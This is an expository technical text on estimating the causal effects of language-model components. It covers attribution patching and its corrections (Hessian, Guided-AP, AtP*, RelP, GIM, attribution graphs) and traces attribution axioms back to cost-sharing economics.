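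The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion. The formula ½f″(z)δ² omits G′, the factor that converts a change in the neuron's output into a change in the metric, so it would usually be wrong even if every later layer were linear. Other figures from the same experiments suggest that the neuron's own nonlinearity matters a great deal. In Pythia-410M, the median error was 35.2% when the estimate started from the neuron's input and 4.3% when it started from the output. In the larger Pythia-2.8B, the errors were 35.4% and 6.2%. Patching a neuron's input has the same true effect as patching its output, and only the activation function lies between them. Starting from the output therefore avoids most of this error without extra computation.

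### Computing the correction

The Hessian for a head with 768 numbers has 589,824 entries, but the correction needs only the product Hδ. A computer can find it without building the matrix:

1. Run a backward pass to get the gradient ∇M, keeping a record of how the gradient was computed.
2. Take the dot product of the gradient with δ, which gives a single number.
3. Run a second backward pass from that number. The result is Hδ, called a Hessian-vector product.
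4. Take the dot product of Hδ with δ, halve it and add it to the linear estimate.

In the worked example, the number in step 2 is δe^(−a). Its slope at a = 0 is −δ, and multiplying that slope by δ/2 gives the quadratic term −δ²/2.

When the change is too large for one quadratic correction, the multi-step form divides it into K equal parts. It computes a new gradient and Hessian-vector product at the start of each part and adds up the results. Each part has a remainder of at most L₃‖δ/K‖³/6, so the total error is at most L₃‖δ‖³/(6K²). With δ = 3 and K = 5 in the worked example, the estimate is 0.885. The true effect is 0.950, and the one-step correction gave −1.5.

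### Results on language models

Zhang and Wang tested the correction on 14 combinations of model and task. For each, they took the five components with the largest true effects, averaged the absolute errors of the estimates and divided by the range of true effects across components. Some of the results, in percent, were:

| Model | Task | Linear estimate | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
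|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Indirect object identification | 18.07 | 12.00 | 2.97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Indirect object identification | 19.78 | 8.42 | 3.54 |
| Pythia-410M | Indirect object identification | 22.34 | 47.48 | 18.03 |
| GPT-2 small | Greater-than | 44.06 | 33.80 | 23.33 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Factual recall | 51.71 | 43.16 | 40.66 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Factual recall | 53.19 | 50.50 | 48.69 |

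On the name task, five steps removed most of the error in GPT-2 small and in Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The result for Pythia-410M resembled the last row of the worked example. Its activation changes were so large that one quadratic correction overshot and more than doubled the error, and five steps left the error only slightly smaller than that of the linear estimate.

The errors on factual recall are harder to explain. Integrated gradients, a method that averages the gradient along the line, had an error of 40.57% in Gemma 2 2B, almost the same as the five-step correction. When applied to one component at a time, both methods should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows. Their similarly large errors suggest a cause other than curvature along the line, perhaps a mismatch between the intervention they estimate and the one used to measure the true effects.

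On the name task in GPT-2 small, head L4H11 had a true effect of 0.765, the seventh largest of 144, but attribution patching estimated 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The one-step correction raised the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The reliability score of 1.32 correctly flagged the head but understated the error, which was 3.4 times the original estimate. Such changes of rank were uncommon. Agreement between the estimated and true rankings of all 144 heads measured 0.568 before correction and 0.567 after.

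### What the correction is for

Zhang and Wang count two backward passes per head for the one-step correction and ten for the five-step correction. Two backward passes take about as much compute as four forward passes. A single forward pass with the head patched measures its effect exactly, so correcting the estimate for a head takes more compute than measuring the effect directly, and the result is less accurate.

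Zhang and Wang argue for the method by comparing it with integrated gradients, which they estimate would take about 25 days of GPU time per task on Llama 3.1 8B. The model has 1,024 heads, and ten steps for each require 10,240 forward and backward passes per prompt. Exact patching of the same heads takes 1,024 forward passes, about a thirtieth of the compute. Zhang and Wang had to measure exact effects anyway to calculate the errors.

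A follow-up paper, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026), shows that correcting the gradient estimate can take longer than exact patching. Each layer of Gemma 2 9B has 14,336 neurons. On the name task, exact patching of every neuron in one layer took 125 seconds. The one-step correction took 19 seconds for only 256 neurons, and the five-step correction took 169 seconds for the same 256. In a separate test on Qwen3-8B, one Hessian-vector product took as long as about 15 exact measurements.

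The reliability score also requires this computation. Zhang and Wang propose computing the score for every component and correcting only the flagged ones, but the score contains the quadratic term, so computing it already gives the one-step correction. Flagging can save computation only on later work, such as further steps or exact patches.

The second-order correction takes little compute if one Hessian-vector product is used for all components at once. On GPT-2 small, a batched run took 1.1 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.4 seconds for attribution patching. However, the batched product also includes interactions between components. When the metric is xy and both variables start at 0, changing x alone has no effect, and the linear estimate is correctly 0. The batched calculation includes the mixed second derivative, which adds a false correction of ½ to each variable's estimate.

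To separate each component's own curvature from its interactions with other components, the calculation can flip the direction of each component's change at random and average over many runs. The interaction terms then cancel and the curvature remains. The number of runs needed grows with the size of the interactions. Zhang, Zheng and Wang measured the typical size of an attention head's interaction terms relative to its own curvature in Qwen3-8B. The median ratio was 5.8 among 32 heads and 77.2 among all 1,152.

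Exact patching is therefore the better use of compute for measuring the effect of an individual component. The batched correction is fast enough for a first survey of a large model, if the experimenter treats its output as a mixture of individual effects and interactions.

### Learning the error from a few exact measurements

Zhang, Zheng and Wang start from the cheapness of exact patching. An exact measurement replaces one estimate with the truth, and it also reveals how wrong that estimate was. If other estimates are wrong in a similar way, the same measurement can improve them too. Their method, Guided-AP, sets the final score of component i to

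- its exact effect, if the experimenter measured it
- gᵢ + cᵢ otherwise, where gᵢ is the attribution patching estimate and cᵢ is a correction learned from the measured errors

On a single prompt, the method measures 256 neurons in a layer. It sorts the neurons by the size of their estimates, divides them into eight equal groups and samples eight neurons from each, for a total of 64. It uses the median error in this sample to correct the estimate for every unmeasured neuron. The other 192 neurons it measures are those with the largest estimates outside the sample. The method uses the median because a few very large errors would distort the mean. For errors of 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.40, the median is 0.02 and the mean is 0.096, which is far too large a correction for four of the five.

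The comparison method uses the same running time to measure the neurons with the largest estimates and leaves the rest uncorrected. Across 100 prompts per task in Gemma 2 9B, Guided-AP's average error was lower than the comparison method's by 17.4% on indirect object identification, 19.9% on subject-verb agreement and 26.2% on factual recall. The reductions were 11% to 24% in Qwen3-14B and 14% to 18% in Qwen3-32B. Some of the improvement may depend on numerical precision, since the Gemma reductions fell to 10.1%, 15.4% and 23.4% when the researchers recomputed the final step of the reference measurements at higher precision.

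Guided-AP reduces errors that were already small. In a subset of 30 prompts per task, the errors of plain attribution patching added up to 1.4–1.8% of the total effect in a layer, and Guided-AP lowered this to 0.7–1.2%. Both Guided-AP and the comparison method found nearly all of the ten most important neurons. The improvement is therefore useful for measuring thousands of small effects accurately, but makes little difference when looking for the largest ones.

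The correction helps only if most of the unmeasured errors have the same sign and similar sizes. The benefit must also outweigh the loss from measuring fewer of the neurons with the largest estimates, and the sample must be representative. When the researchers instead took the median error from the neurons with the largest estimates, the resulting error was 1.93 times that of measurement alone on indirect object identification and 1.80 times on subject-verb agreement.

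How much time Guided-AP saves depends on the accuracy required. Guided-AP took 2.1 seconds per layer to bring the average error below 1% on indirect object identification in Gemma 2 9B, while measurement alone took 16.4 seconds. On subject-verb agreement, measurement alone was faster, taking 0.4 seconds compared with 1.3 for Guided-AP. On factual recall, Guided-AP missed the target, with an error of 1.2%.

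### Average effects over many prompts

A second version of Guided-AP estimates a component's average effect over a set of prompts. The researchers made 1,600 exact measurements on 50 calibration prompts and calculated the mean error for each measured attention head. They then added each head's mean error to its average estimate on 100 new prompts, where they made no exact measurements.

| Task | Change in error, Qwen3-8B | Change in error, Qwen2.5-7B |
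|---|---|---|
| Factual recall | −75% | −79% |
| Subject-verb agreement | −19% | −25% |
| Indirect object identification | +5% | +52% |

Only the factual recall results support a strong claim. Zhang, Zheng and Wang don't regard the gains on subject-verb agreement as established. On indirect object identification, the correction made the averages for Qwen2.5-7B much worse. A correction reduces the error of an average only if it has the same sign as that error and is less than twice as large. The calibration measurements favoured heads with large estimates on each prompt, so a head's mean error in calibration could differ from its mean error over all prompts. The researchers consider this selection bias a likely reason for the failure on indirect object identification.

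Calibration also takes time, so it isn't worthwhile in short studies. Where the correction helped, the projected break-even point was between about 500 and 2,700 prompts. With fewer prompts, spending the same time on exact measurements gave better averages.

Neither version is designed to find important components with small estimates. On a single prompt, the extra measurements go to components with large estimates, and the median is insensitive to unusual errors. A neuron with a small estimate is measured exactly only if it falls in the random sample of 64 from the 14,336 neurons in a Gemma layer, about 0.4%.

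## How saturation and cancellation hide important components

A false negative is a component that has a large measured effect but receives a small score. An experimenter who checks the highest-ranked components with exact patching will soon notice any that the method overestimated, but has no reason to check one near the bottom of the list. Attribution patching produces false negatives mainly when the gradient is close to zero at the starting activation even though a larger change would alter the output, or when a component affects the output by several routes whose estimated effects nearly cancel.

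### A flat region

The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. Let x be 2 on the clean run and 0 on the corrupted run. Noising x lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the effect is 1. The slope at 2 is zero, so attribution patching estimates an effect of 0. The second derivative is also zero, so the Hessian correction adds nothing. Researchers call a flat region like this saturation. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan used the same function in 2017 to criticise the use of gradients as attributions.

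Zhang and Wang set the reliability score to infinity whenever the linear estimate is zero. This flags the component, but the one-step correction still leaves the estimate at zero. Splitting the change into five steps gives an estimate of 0.8, because the last two steps start below x = 1, where the slope is 1.

Starting from the corrupted run produces the opposite error. The slope at 0 is 1 and the change in x is 2, so the estimated denoising effect is 2, twice the true value. A large gap between the two estimates can therefore indicate saturation, though it can also reflect a real difference between the noising and denoising effects.

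### Saturated attention

The softmax function in attention has similar flat regions. At each position, an attention head computes a query and takes its dot product with the key from that position and from every earlier one. Softmax turns the resulting attention scores into attention weights that add up to 1, and the head uses these weights to average another set of vectors, the values. An experimenter can patch queries, keys and values as separate components.

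Suppose a head splits its attention between two positions with scores of 8 and 0, and the metric is the weight on the first position, w = 1/(1 + e^(−8)) = 0.9997. Patching in the corrupted key for the first position lowers its score to −2 and its weight to 0.119, an effect of 0.880. On the clean run, the slope of the weight with respect to the score is w(1 − w) = 0.000335. Multiplying this by the score change of 10 gives an estimate of 0.0034, about 260 times too small. Adding the quadratic term raises the estimate to 0.020, which is still 44 times too small. The reliability score is 5, which is high enough to flag the estimate but far below the actual relative error of about 260.

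Kramár and colleagues reported this problem in 2024, in experiments on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. One test on the largest, Pythia-12B, used a clean prompt that paired Barcelona with Spain and a corrupted prompt that paired Beijing with China. They ranked the queries, keys, values and head outputs by exact noising effect and compared this ranking with the one from attribution patching. Attribution patching ranked some components much too low, and many of these were queries and keys. Patching many of these queries and keys caused a large change in an attention weight, as one would expect if saturation was the cause.

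Their query-key fix recalculates the attention weights before making a linear estimate:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store the queries and keys.
2. Take one query or key from the corrupted run, keep the other queries and keys from the clean run, and recompute the softmax.
3. Subtract the clean attention weights from the new ones.
4. Multiply each change in weight by the gradient of the metric with respect to that weight, and add up the products.

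In the two-position example, the weights change by −0.880 and +0.880. The gradients with respect to the weights are 1 and 0, so the fix recovers the full effect of 0.880.

The fix takes less compute than two forward passes for all queries and keys. Recomputing all the attention weights for each key would take time proportional to the cube of the prompt length. Kramár and colleagues reduced this to the square, because changing one key alters only one score for each query. The weights on the other positions stay in the same proportion to one another, so only one new weight per query needs calculating.

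The fix applies only to queries and keys that the experimenter patches directly. If an earlier neuron affects the output by changing the query of a saturated head, the neuron's gradient still passes through the flat softmax and stays close to zero.

### Cancelling routes

A component's direct effect travels straight through the residual stream to the output, while its indirect effect passes through later layers. Suppose a neuron has a direct effect of 1 and an indirect effect of −0.9 through layer 20, for a total of 0.1. If the linear estimate overstates the size of the indirect effect by 11%, making it −1, the estimated total is 0 and the neuron appears to have no effect.

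Kramár and colleagues address this with GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass with one layer removed each time. To remove a layer, they set the gradient at its output to zero, which discards every effect that passes through it. A component's score is

(1/(L − 1)) × the sum over layers of |estimate with that layer removed|

where L is the number of layers. The divisor is L − 1 because removing the component's own layer always makes its estimate zero.

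If the neuron in the example belonged to Pythia-12B, which has 36 layers, removing layer 20 would leave only the direct effect, so that estimate would be 1. The other 35 estimates would be 0, either because the two routes still cancel or because the removed layer is the neuron's own. The score would be 1/35, or about 0.029. This is less than the true effect of 0.1, but the neuron could still rank above the many components that have almost no effect by any route.

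GradDrop needs one backward pass for each of a model's L layers, or 36 for Pythia-12B. Reusing intermediate results reduces this to the equivalent of (L + 1)/2 passes, or 18.5 for Pythia-12B. The number of passes doesn't depend on the number of components.

On the Barcelona prompt, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the most important neurons that attribution patching had missed. To check whether cancellation was the cause, Kramár and colleagues divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. For the three most significant neurons that GradDrop corrected, the ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among components with any direct effect. The first two ratios mean that indirect effects offset most of the direct effect. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

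Averaging absolute values discards the direction of an effect. It can also give a high score to a component whose effects along different routes actually cancel. Kramár and colleagues accept some overestimates, which exact patching will reveal. They call the combination of GradDrop and the query-key fix AtP*, and recommend it for single pairs of prompts. Cancellation tends to vary from prompt to prompt, so GradDrop helps less with averages over many pairs. For these averages, they recommend the query-key fix alone for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons.

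### Relevance patching

Some later methods change how the backward pass treats particular operations throughout the network. They leave the forward pass unchanged, but the backward pass no longer computes gradients of the metric.

Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, adapted layer-wise relevance propagation, a 2015 method for attributing a network's output to its inputs. Their method, relevance patching or RelP, multiplies the change in an activation by a coefficient from this modified backward pass. It takes as many passes as attribution patching. The coefficients follow separate rules for different operations:

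- For an activation function, RelP uses the ratio of output to input in place of the slope.
- For layer normalisation, RelP treats the number that divides the residual stream as a constant.
- For a gate, which multiplies two results computed from the same input, RelP halves the gradient.
- For a linear operation, RelP can use the ordinary slope.

GPT-2 and Pythia use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU defined as GELU(z) = zΦ(z), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. Suppose GELU replaces ReLU in the example, so that f(x) = 1 − GELU(1 − x). Noising x from 2 to 0 still has an effect of exactly 1. The slope at x = 2 is −0.083, so attribution patching estimates −0.17, which has the wrong sign. RelP uses Φ(−1) = 0.159 as its coefficient and estimates 0.32, which has the correct sign but is less than a third of the true effect.

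The ratio of output to input is the average slope between zero and the current input. This makes the rule exact for an activation function when a patch sets its input to zero, but not for patches in general. With ReLU, the ratio and the slope are both 0 for every negative input, so RelP gives 0 in the original example.

The rule for layer normalisation, which treats the divisor as a constant, corrects a different kind of flatness. Because normalisation rescales the residual stream, doubling the whole stream leaves the result almost unchanged. The slope in that direction is therefore close to zero, and so is the linear estimate of the effect of removing the whole stream, even though removing it would leave the next block without input. The rule avoids this error, but it leaves out how normalisation enlarges the other components' contributions when one shrinks.

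The halving rule corrects double counting. In the product x × x at x = 3, setting x to zero lowers the result by 9. The gradient is 6, so the linear estimate is 6 × 3 = 18, and halving it gives the correct 9. For a small change, the linear estimate is more accurate without halving. Lowering x to 2.9 reduces the product by 0.59, while the linear estimate is 0.60 and the halved estimate is 0.30.

Layer-wise relevance propagation also has a rule that treats attention weights as constants. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues didn't use it in their experiments, so their backward pass still went through the softmax, and saturated attention could still hide a component. They report smaller gains for attention outputs than for the residual stream and feed-forward blocks.

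RelP also remains a linear estimate. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, used similar modified gradients to find neurons in attention heads that would make Llama 3.2 3B translate English words into French. When they tested a random selection from the 16 neurons with the highest predicted effects, some lowered the logit of the correct word. The effects were also nonlinear in the strength of the intervention, and pairs of neurons interacted.

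### Redundant attention scores

A gradient can also be small because another position carries the same information, which is the OR pattern within a single head. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, call this attention self-repair. If a head's score for one position falls, the softmax moves weight to other positions, and the output barely changes if their values are similar to the first position's. Unlike patching the saturated key, patching a redundant score alone has a small effect even when the effect is measured exactly.

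Let sⱼ be the attention weight on position j and gⱼ the gradient of the metric with respect to that weight. The gradient with respect to the attention score is

sⱼ × the sum over other positions k of sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

If two positions share nearly all the weight and have the same g, the difference between their g values is zero. Every other term is small because the other weights are small.

Edin and colleagues propose Gradient Interaction Modifications (GIM), which recomputes the softmax for the backward pass at a higher temperature. It divides the scores by a number greater than 1 (2 in their experiments), which makes the weights more equal. Positions with little weight then contribute more to the sum.

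Suppose three positions have scores of 4, 4 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0, and the metric is the head's output. The weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.009, and the slope with respect to each of the first two scores is 0.0045. At temperature 2 the weights are 0.468, 0.468 and 0.063, and the same formula gives a slope of 0.030. The table compares the resulting estimates with the true fall in the output.

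| Change | True effect | Ordinary gradient | Gradient with temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score falls from 4 to 0 | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.119 |
| Both scores fall from 4 to 0 | 0.324 | 0.036 | 0.237 |

The higher temperature brings the estimate much closer to the joint effect but makes the estimate for a single score 14 times too large. (The exact derivative would also divide the slope by the temperature, which would halve the figures in the last column.) The higher temperature also helps with the saturated key from earlier, raising the estimate from 0.0034 to 0.18, though the true effect is 0.880.

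Edin and colleagues found attention self-repair in every input they examined, averaging 65 to 1,200 cases per input depending on the model and dataset. These counts depend on the thresholds they used to define a case. In Llama 3.2 1B, the gradient at the higher temperature approximated the joint effect of removing the two largest scores better than the ordinary gradient did.

GIM also freezes the divisor in layer normalisation and halves the gradient where the network multiplies two results. These changes seem to account for much of its advantage in attributing predictions to input words. On a set of yes-or-no questions, Edin and colleagues measured how strongly Llama 3.2 1B's prediction depended on the words GIM ranked highest. The full method scored 0.69, and it scored 0.68 without the higher temperature, 0.45 without the halving and 0.36 without the frozen divisor. The temperature mattered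 more in some other tests.

Whether a joint effect is the right target depends on the question. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that GIM assumes a change will affect all the interacting scores together, which may be false for a particular component. GIM therefore can't show that removing one component alone would have little effect because another would take over. When Zhang and Wang compared GIM's scores with the exact effects of single heads, GIM did significantly worse than attribution patching on 12 of 13 tasks. On indirect object identification in GPT-2 small, its error was 54.7%, about three times that of attribution patching. Zhang and Wang note that GIM was designed to find circuits made of connections between components, rather than to estimate the effects of single heads.

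### Frozen attention in attribution graphs

Another approach is to hold the nonlinear operations fixed and study only the linear computation that remains. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use it to draw attribution graphs, which show how learned features in a model influence one another and the output on a particular prompt. They first train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the feed-forward blocks from a small number of active features. For each prompt they then:

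1. Replace the feed-forward blocks with the transcoder, and add an error term for whatever it fails to reproduce.
2. Fix the attention weights and the divisors in layer normalisation at the values they had on that prompt.
3. Calculate the influence of one feature on another as the activation of the source feature times the slope of the target feature's input.

With these parts fixed, the input to each feature is exactly the sum of the influences on it, including the error terms and any constant terms, so there is no linearisation error between one feature and the next. The only remaining nonlinearity is each feature's own activation function, which outputs zero unless its input exceeds a threshold.

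The graph leaves out every effect that works by changing an attention weight. In the example of the saturated key, it would assign the key an effect of exactly 0. Ameisen and colleagues give an example from Claude 3.5 Haiku in which the prompt mentions Aunt Sally and later ends with "Aunt". The graph shows that the model predicted "Sally" because information came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to that word. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph likewise traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt, but left out how the model recognised 1945 as the correct year. Ameisen and colleagues consider their graphs essentially useless for many prompts of this kind.

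Thresholds can also hide important features. A feature that other features have suppressed is inactive, so the graph omits it by default, even if its inactivity matters. Ameisen and colleagues found such a case in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where features for familiar people and facts suppress features that represent being unable to answer. To find suppressed features, they compared prompts about known and unknown names.

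Exact calculations in the frozen model also don't guarantee accurate predictions about the original. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in both models and found that, one layer later, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions. The effects differed more in later layers, especially in size. They suspect that the frozen divisors are partly responsible, since normalisation in the original model would adjust to each change.

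*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen et al., 2025) recovers part of the missing information by expanding attention scores into sums over pairs of features. This is possible because an attention score is a product of a query and a key, each of which is a sum of contributions from features. For the question about the war, the expansion showed that heads attended to the right option because of features that mark correct answers. Moving these features to another option changed the model's answer. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis et al., 2026) also traces why heads attend where they do, using ACC++, which doesn't need a replacement model.

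A feature can contribute a large share of an attention score but have little effect on the attention weight. In the two-position example, removing a feature that contributes 3 of the 8 points lowers the weight only from 0.9997 to 0.993. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't directly explain how positions compete for attention. They also saw evidence that heads compensate for one another. To stop the model from predicting "Sally", they had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, fewer than half as many heads were enough. Freezing attention can therefore make an intervention look more powerful than it would be in the intact model.

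### Curvature in later layers

Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error in attribution patching to later layers, and object that AtP* and GIM correct only local nonlinearity. They are right about the query-key fix, which calculates the new attention weights exactly but treats everything after them as linear. Suppose a later layer turns the weight w from the two-position example into the metric 1 − ReLU(1 − 2w), which is flat when w is above 0.5. Patching the key still lowers w from 0.9997 to 0.119, and the metric falls from 1 to 0.24. The fix finds the correct change in w but multiplies it by a gradient of zero, so it estimates no effect.

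The objection is less accurate for RelP and GIM, which apply their rules in every layer that the backward pass crosses, including those after the patched component. But each rule still replaces a slope with another fixed number that doesn't depend on the size of the patch. The Hessian correction includes all the later layers, but it also gives 0 in this example because the metric is flat at the starting point. Zhang and Wang left AtP* and RelP out of their experiments because these methods score different kinds of components, so the results don't show how much error from later layers remains in either method.

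## Axioms for attribution and their origin in cost sharing

AtP* and the Hessian correction are both meant to bring a score closer to a measured effect. Some researchers instead start from axioms, which are properties that a good score should have, and look for methods that satisfy them. Most of these axioms come from economics, where they apply to dividing a shared cost.

### Dividing a shared bill

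The Tennessee Valley Authority, a US public agency created in the 1930s, built dams that served navigation, flood control and power generation. The law required it to divide the cost among these purposes. According to *Cost Allocation* (Young, 1985), separate systems would have cost $163.5 million for navigation, $140.8 million for flood control and $250.1 million for power, a total of $554.4 million, while one system for all three cost $412.6 million.

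Two obvious rules for dividing this bill produce charges that don't add up to it. If the agency charges each purpose its stand-alone cost, it collects $141.9 million too much. If it charges each purpose its incremental cost, which is what it would save by dropping that purpose and keeping the other two, the charges are $45.2 million, $33.8 million and $111.0 million. Their total is $190.0 million, less than half the bill.

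A chapter by Mirman, Tauman and Zang in Young's book works through an example in which the two users are products made in the same factory. Each day the factory makes 40 units of product A and 200 units of product B. It has a cheap machine that runs for 400 minutes a day and more expensive machines for the rest of the work.

| Product | Minutes per unit, cheap machine | Cost per unit, cheap machine | Cost per unit, expensive machine |
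|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | $1 | $10 |
| B | 2 | $3 | $25 |

Either product alone would fit on the cheap machine, where A would cost $40 and B $600. Together they need 440 minutes, which is more than that machine has. The cheapest plan makes all of B on the cheap machine for $600 and all of A on the expensive ones for $400. The total of $1,000 is $360 more than the two products would cost separately, and the factory has to decide which product should bear the difference.

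The Shapley value averages each product's share of the cost over the orders in which the products could be added. If A is added first, its share is $40 and B's is the remaining $960. If B is added first, its share is $600 and A's is $400. The averages are $220 for A and $780 for B.

The Aumann-Shapley method raises both quantities from zero in fixed proportion and charges each product its marginal cost along the way. For the first 10/11 of the way, everything fits on the cheap machine, and the marginal costs are $1 for A and $3 for B. After that, another unit of A costs $10. Another unit of B costs $21, which is $3 for its own production and $18 for moving two units of A to an expensive machine. Averaged over the whole increase, the marginal costs are $1.82 for A and $4.64 for B, so the method charges about $73 to A and about $927 to B.

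Both methods collect exactly $1,000. Mirman, Tauman and Zang prefer the Aumann-Shapley method because it doesn't depend on how the accountants label the products. If the accountants list B as two products of 10 and 190 units, A's bill falls from $220 to $190 under the Shapley value but stays at $73 under the Aumann-Shapley method, although production hasn't changed.

### From game theory to neural networks

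Lloyd Shapley introduced his value in 1953 for games in which players form coalitions. *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967) describes it as a player's expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random. Each player either joins fully or stays out. In 1962 the economist Martin Shubik proposed using the value to divide joint costs within a firm.

Aumann and Shapley (1968), in *Values of Non-Atomic Games, Part I*, extended the Shapley value to games with infinitely many players, none of whom matters individually, and published the full theory as a book in 1974. The extension suits bills that depend on quantities, because each tiny unit of demand can count as a player. Billera, Heath and Raanan (1978), in *Internal Telephone Billing Rates*, used it to set telephone charges at Cornell University, which bought its service in bulk and had to recover the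 full cost from many small users at fair rates.

In 1982 Billera and Heath, and independently Mirman and Tauman, derived the same prices from requirements on the prices themselves, without game theory. In *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, a 1995 working paper published in the *Journal of Economic Theory* in 1999, Friedman and Moulin compared the main methods by the axioms each satisfies.

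*Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* (Sun and Sundararajan, 2011) applied cost-sharing theory to questions such as why an advertiser's spending rose from one week to the next. In 2017, Sundararajan and colleagues applied the Aumann-Shapley method to neural networks and called it integrated gradients.

| Cost sharing | Neural network |
|---|---|
| User or product | Input feature or component |
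| Quantity demanded | Actual value or clean activation |
| Zero demand | Baseline |
| Cost function | Metric as a function of the features or activations |
| Total bill | Change in the metric from baseline to actual value |
| Stand-alone cost | Denoising effect |
| Incremental cost | Noising effect |

The last two rows hold when the corrupted activations serve as the baseline. The dams then resemble the OR function, because the purposes share facilities and each adds little to the cost once the others are in place. The factory resembles the AND function, and its extra $360 is the interaction between the two products. An attention head's output is a list of numbers, but each number can be treated as a variable, and the head's score is then the sum of those variables' scores.

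The analogy with cost sharing is imperfect. Sun and Sundararajan point out that a cost function never falls as demand rises, while the functions in attribution problems can fall as their inputs rise. Negative scores therefore make sense, even though negative bills usually don't. Cost sharing also has a natural baseline of zero demand, whereas a network has many possible baselines.

Cost sharing and attribution also differ in purpose. Young suggests judging a fairness principle by whether parties with different interests would voluntarily accept it. Attention heads have no interests, so an argument from fairness doesn't apply to them. For each axiom, we need a separate reason to think it makes scores more informative about the network.

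### Totals and irrelevant variables

Let F be the function, x the actual values, x′ the baseline and aᵢ the score of variable i. Completeness, which economists call efficiency or budget balance, is the requirement that

a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ = F(x) − F(x′)

A public utility needs completeness to cover its costs exactly. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) explains that, for a network, completeness makes the size and sign of a score meaningful, because aᵢ is then the part of the change in output assigned to variable i.

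Scoring each input by its gradient times its change violates completeness. In an example from Sun and Sundararajan, a firm's spending on an imported material is the quantity times the price times the exchange rate. The quantity rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises by 86, from 4 to 90. The gradients at the final values give scores of 18, 82.5 and 30, which add up to 130.5. The gradients at the initial values give scores of 1, 44 and 2, which add up to 47.

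Sensitivity(a) applies when x and x′ differ in a single variable i. If F(x) ≠ F(x′), then aᵢ must be nonzero, because nothing else could have caused the change in output. The gradient violates this in the saturation example. Sundararajan and colleagues derive Sensitivity(a) from completeness. The derivation also requires unchanged variables to score zero, since a method could otherwise assign the whole change to one of them. Path methods meet this condition.

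The dummy axiom, or Sensitivity(b), requires that aᵢ = 0 if changing variable i never changes F, whatever the values of the other variables. A user who never affects the cost shouldn't pay, and a nonzero score for an unused feature would misdescribe the model. In OR, when both variables are 1, noising either one alone has no effect, but neither is a dummy, because each affects the output when the other is 0.

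*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2020) shows that a common version of the Shapley value violates the dummy axiom, which requires a score of zero for any feature the model ignores. This version treats a missing feature as unknown and averages the model's output over the training examples that match the known features. In the paper's example, the model computes y² and ignores x. Nearly all the training examples have x = 1 and y equal to 1 or 2, but a very rare one has x = y = 5. For the rare example, the output of 25 exceeds the average by about 22.5. Either value of 5 is enough to identify the example, so x and y split this difference equally and each score about 11.25.

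The same thing happened with a model that Sundararajan and Najmi trained to predict the progression of diabetes. The model ignored seven of its ten features, but all seven received nonzero scores. In a fairness audit, such scores could suggest that a model uses a protected characteristic when it doesn't. Setting missing features to a fixed baseline instead gives unused features a score of zero.

### Sums of functions and interchangeable variables

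Linearity requires the scores for αF + βG to equal α times the scores for F plus β times the scores for G. In accounting, this means a division's total charge doesn't depend on whether the accountants divide maintenance and marketing costs separately or together. For a language model, it means a component's score for the logit difference equals its score for the right answer's logit minus its score for the wrong answer's logit. Linearity doesn't provide a similar way to calculate scores for probabilities from scores for logits, because softmax isn't linear.

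Taking absolute values of attribution scores, as Kramár and colleagues do, violates linearity. If a component raises one logit by 1 and lowers another by 1, its effect on the first minus the second is 2. Subtracting the signed scores gives 2, but subtracting the absolute scores, which are both 1, gives 0.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, keep linearity but argue that completeness and the dummy axiom are too restrictive. Any smooth function can be split into a linear approximation and a remainder. Linearity lets a method score the two parts separately, and the other two axioms require the scores for the linear part to be the gradient times the change in the input. They prove that the scores for the remainder are small if the function has little curvature and the method responds smoothly to changes in the function. They conclude that methods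 satisfying the three axioms resemble the gradient times the input and may share its faults.

The result is much weaker for strongly curved functions. In a smoothed version of the saturation example, the gradient at the actual value is almost zero, but completeness and the dummy axiom still require a score of 1, so nearly all of that score comes from the remainder.

Symmetry requires aᵢ to equal aⱼ when swapping variables i and j never changes F and the two have equal actual values and equal baselines. Any difference between their scores would come from the method rather than the function. Switching variables from baseline to actual value in a fixed order, and scoring each by the resulting change in F, violates symmetry. In OR, the first variable switched gets a score of 1 and the other gets 0, while in AND the last one gets the 1. These scores satisfy completeness, linearity and the dummy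 axiom, so those three axioms still allow an arbitrary choice of order to determine the result.

### Units and amounts

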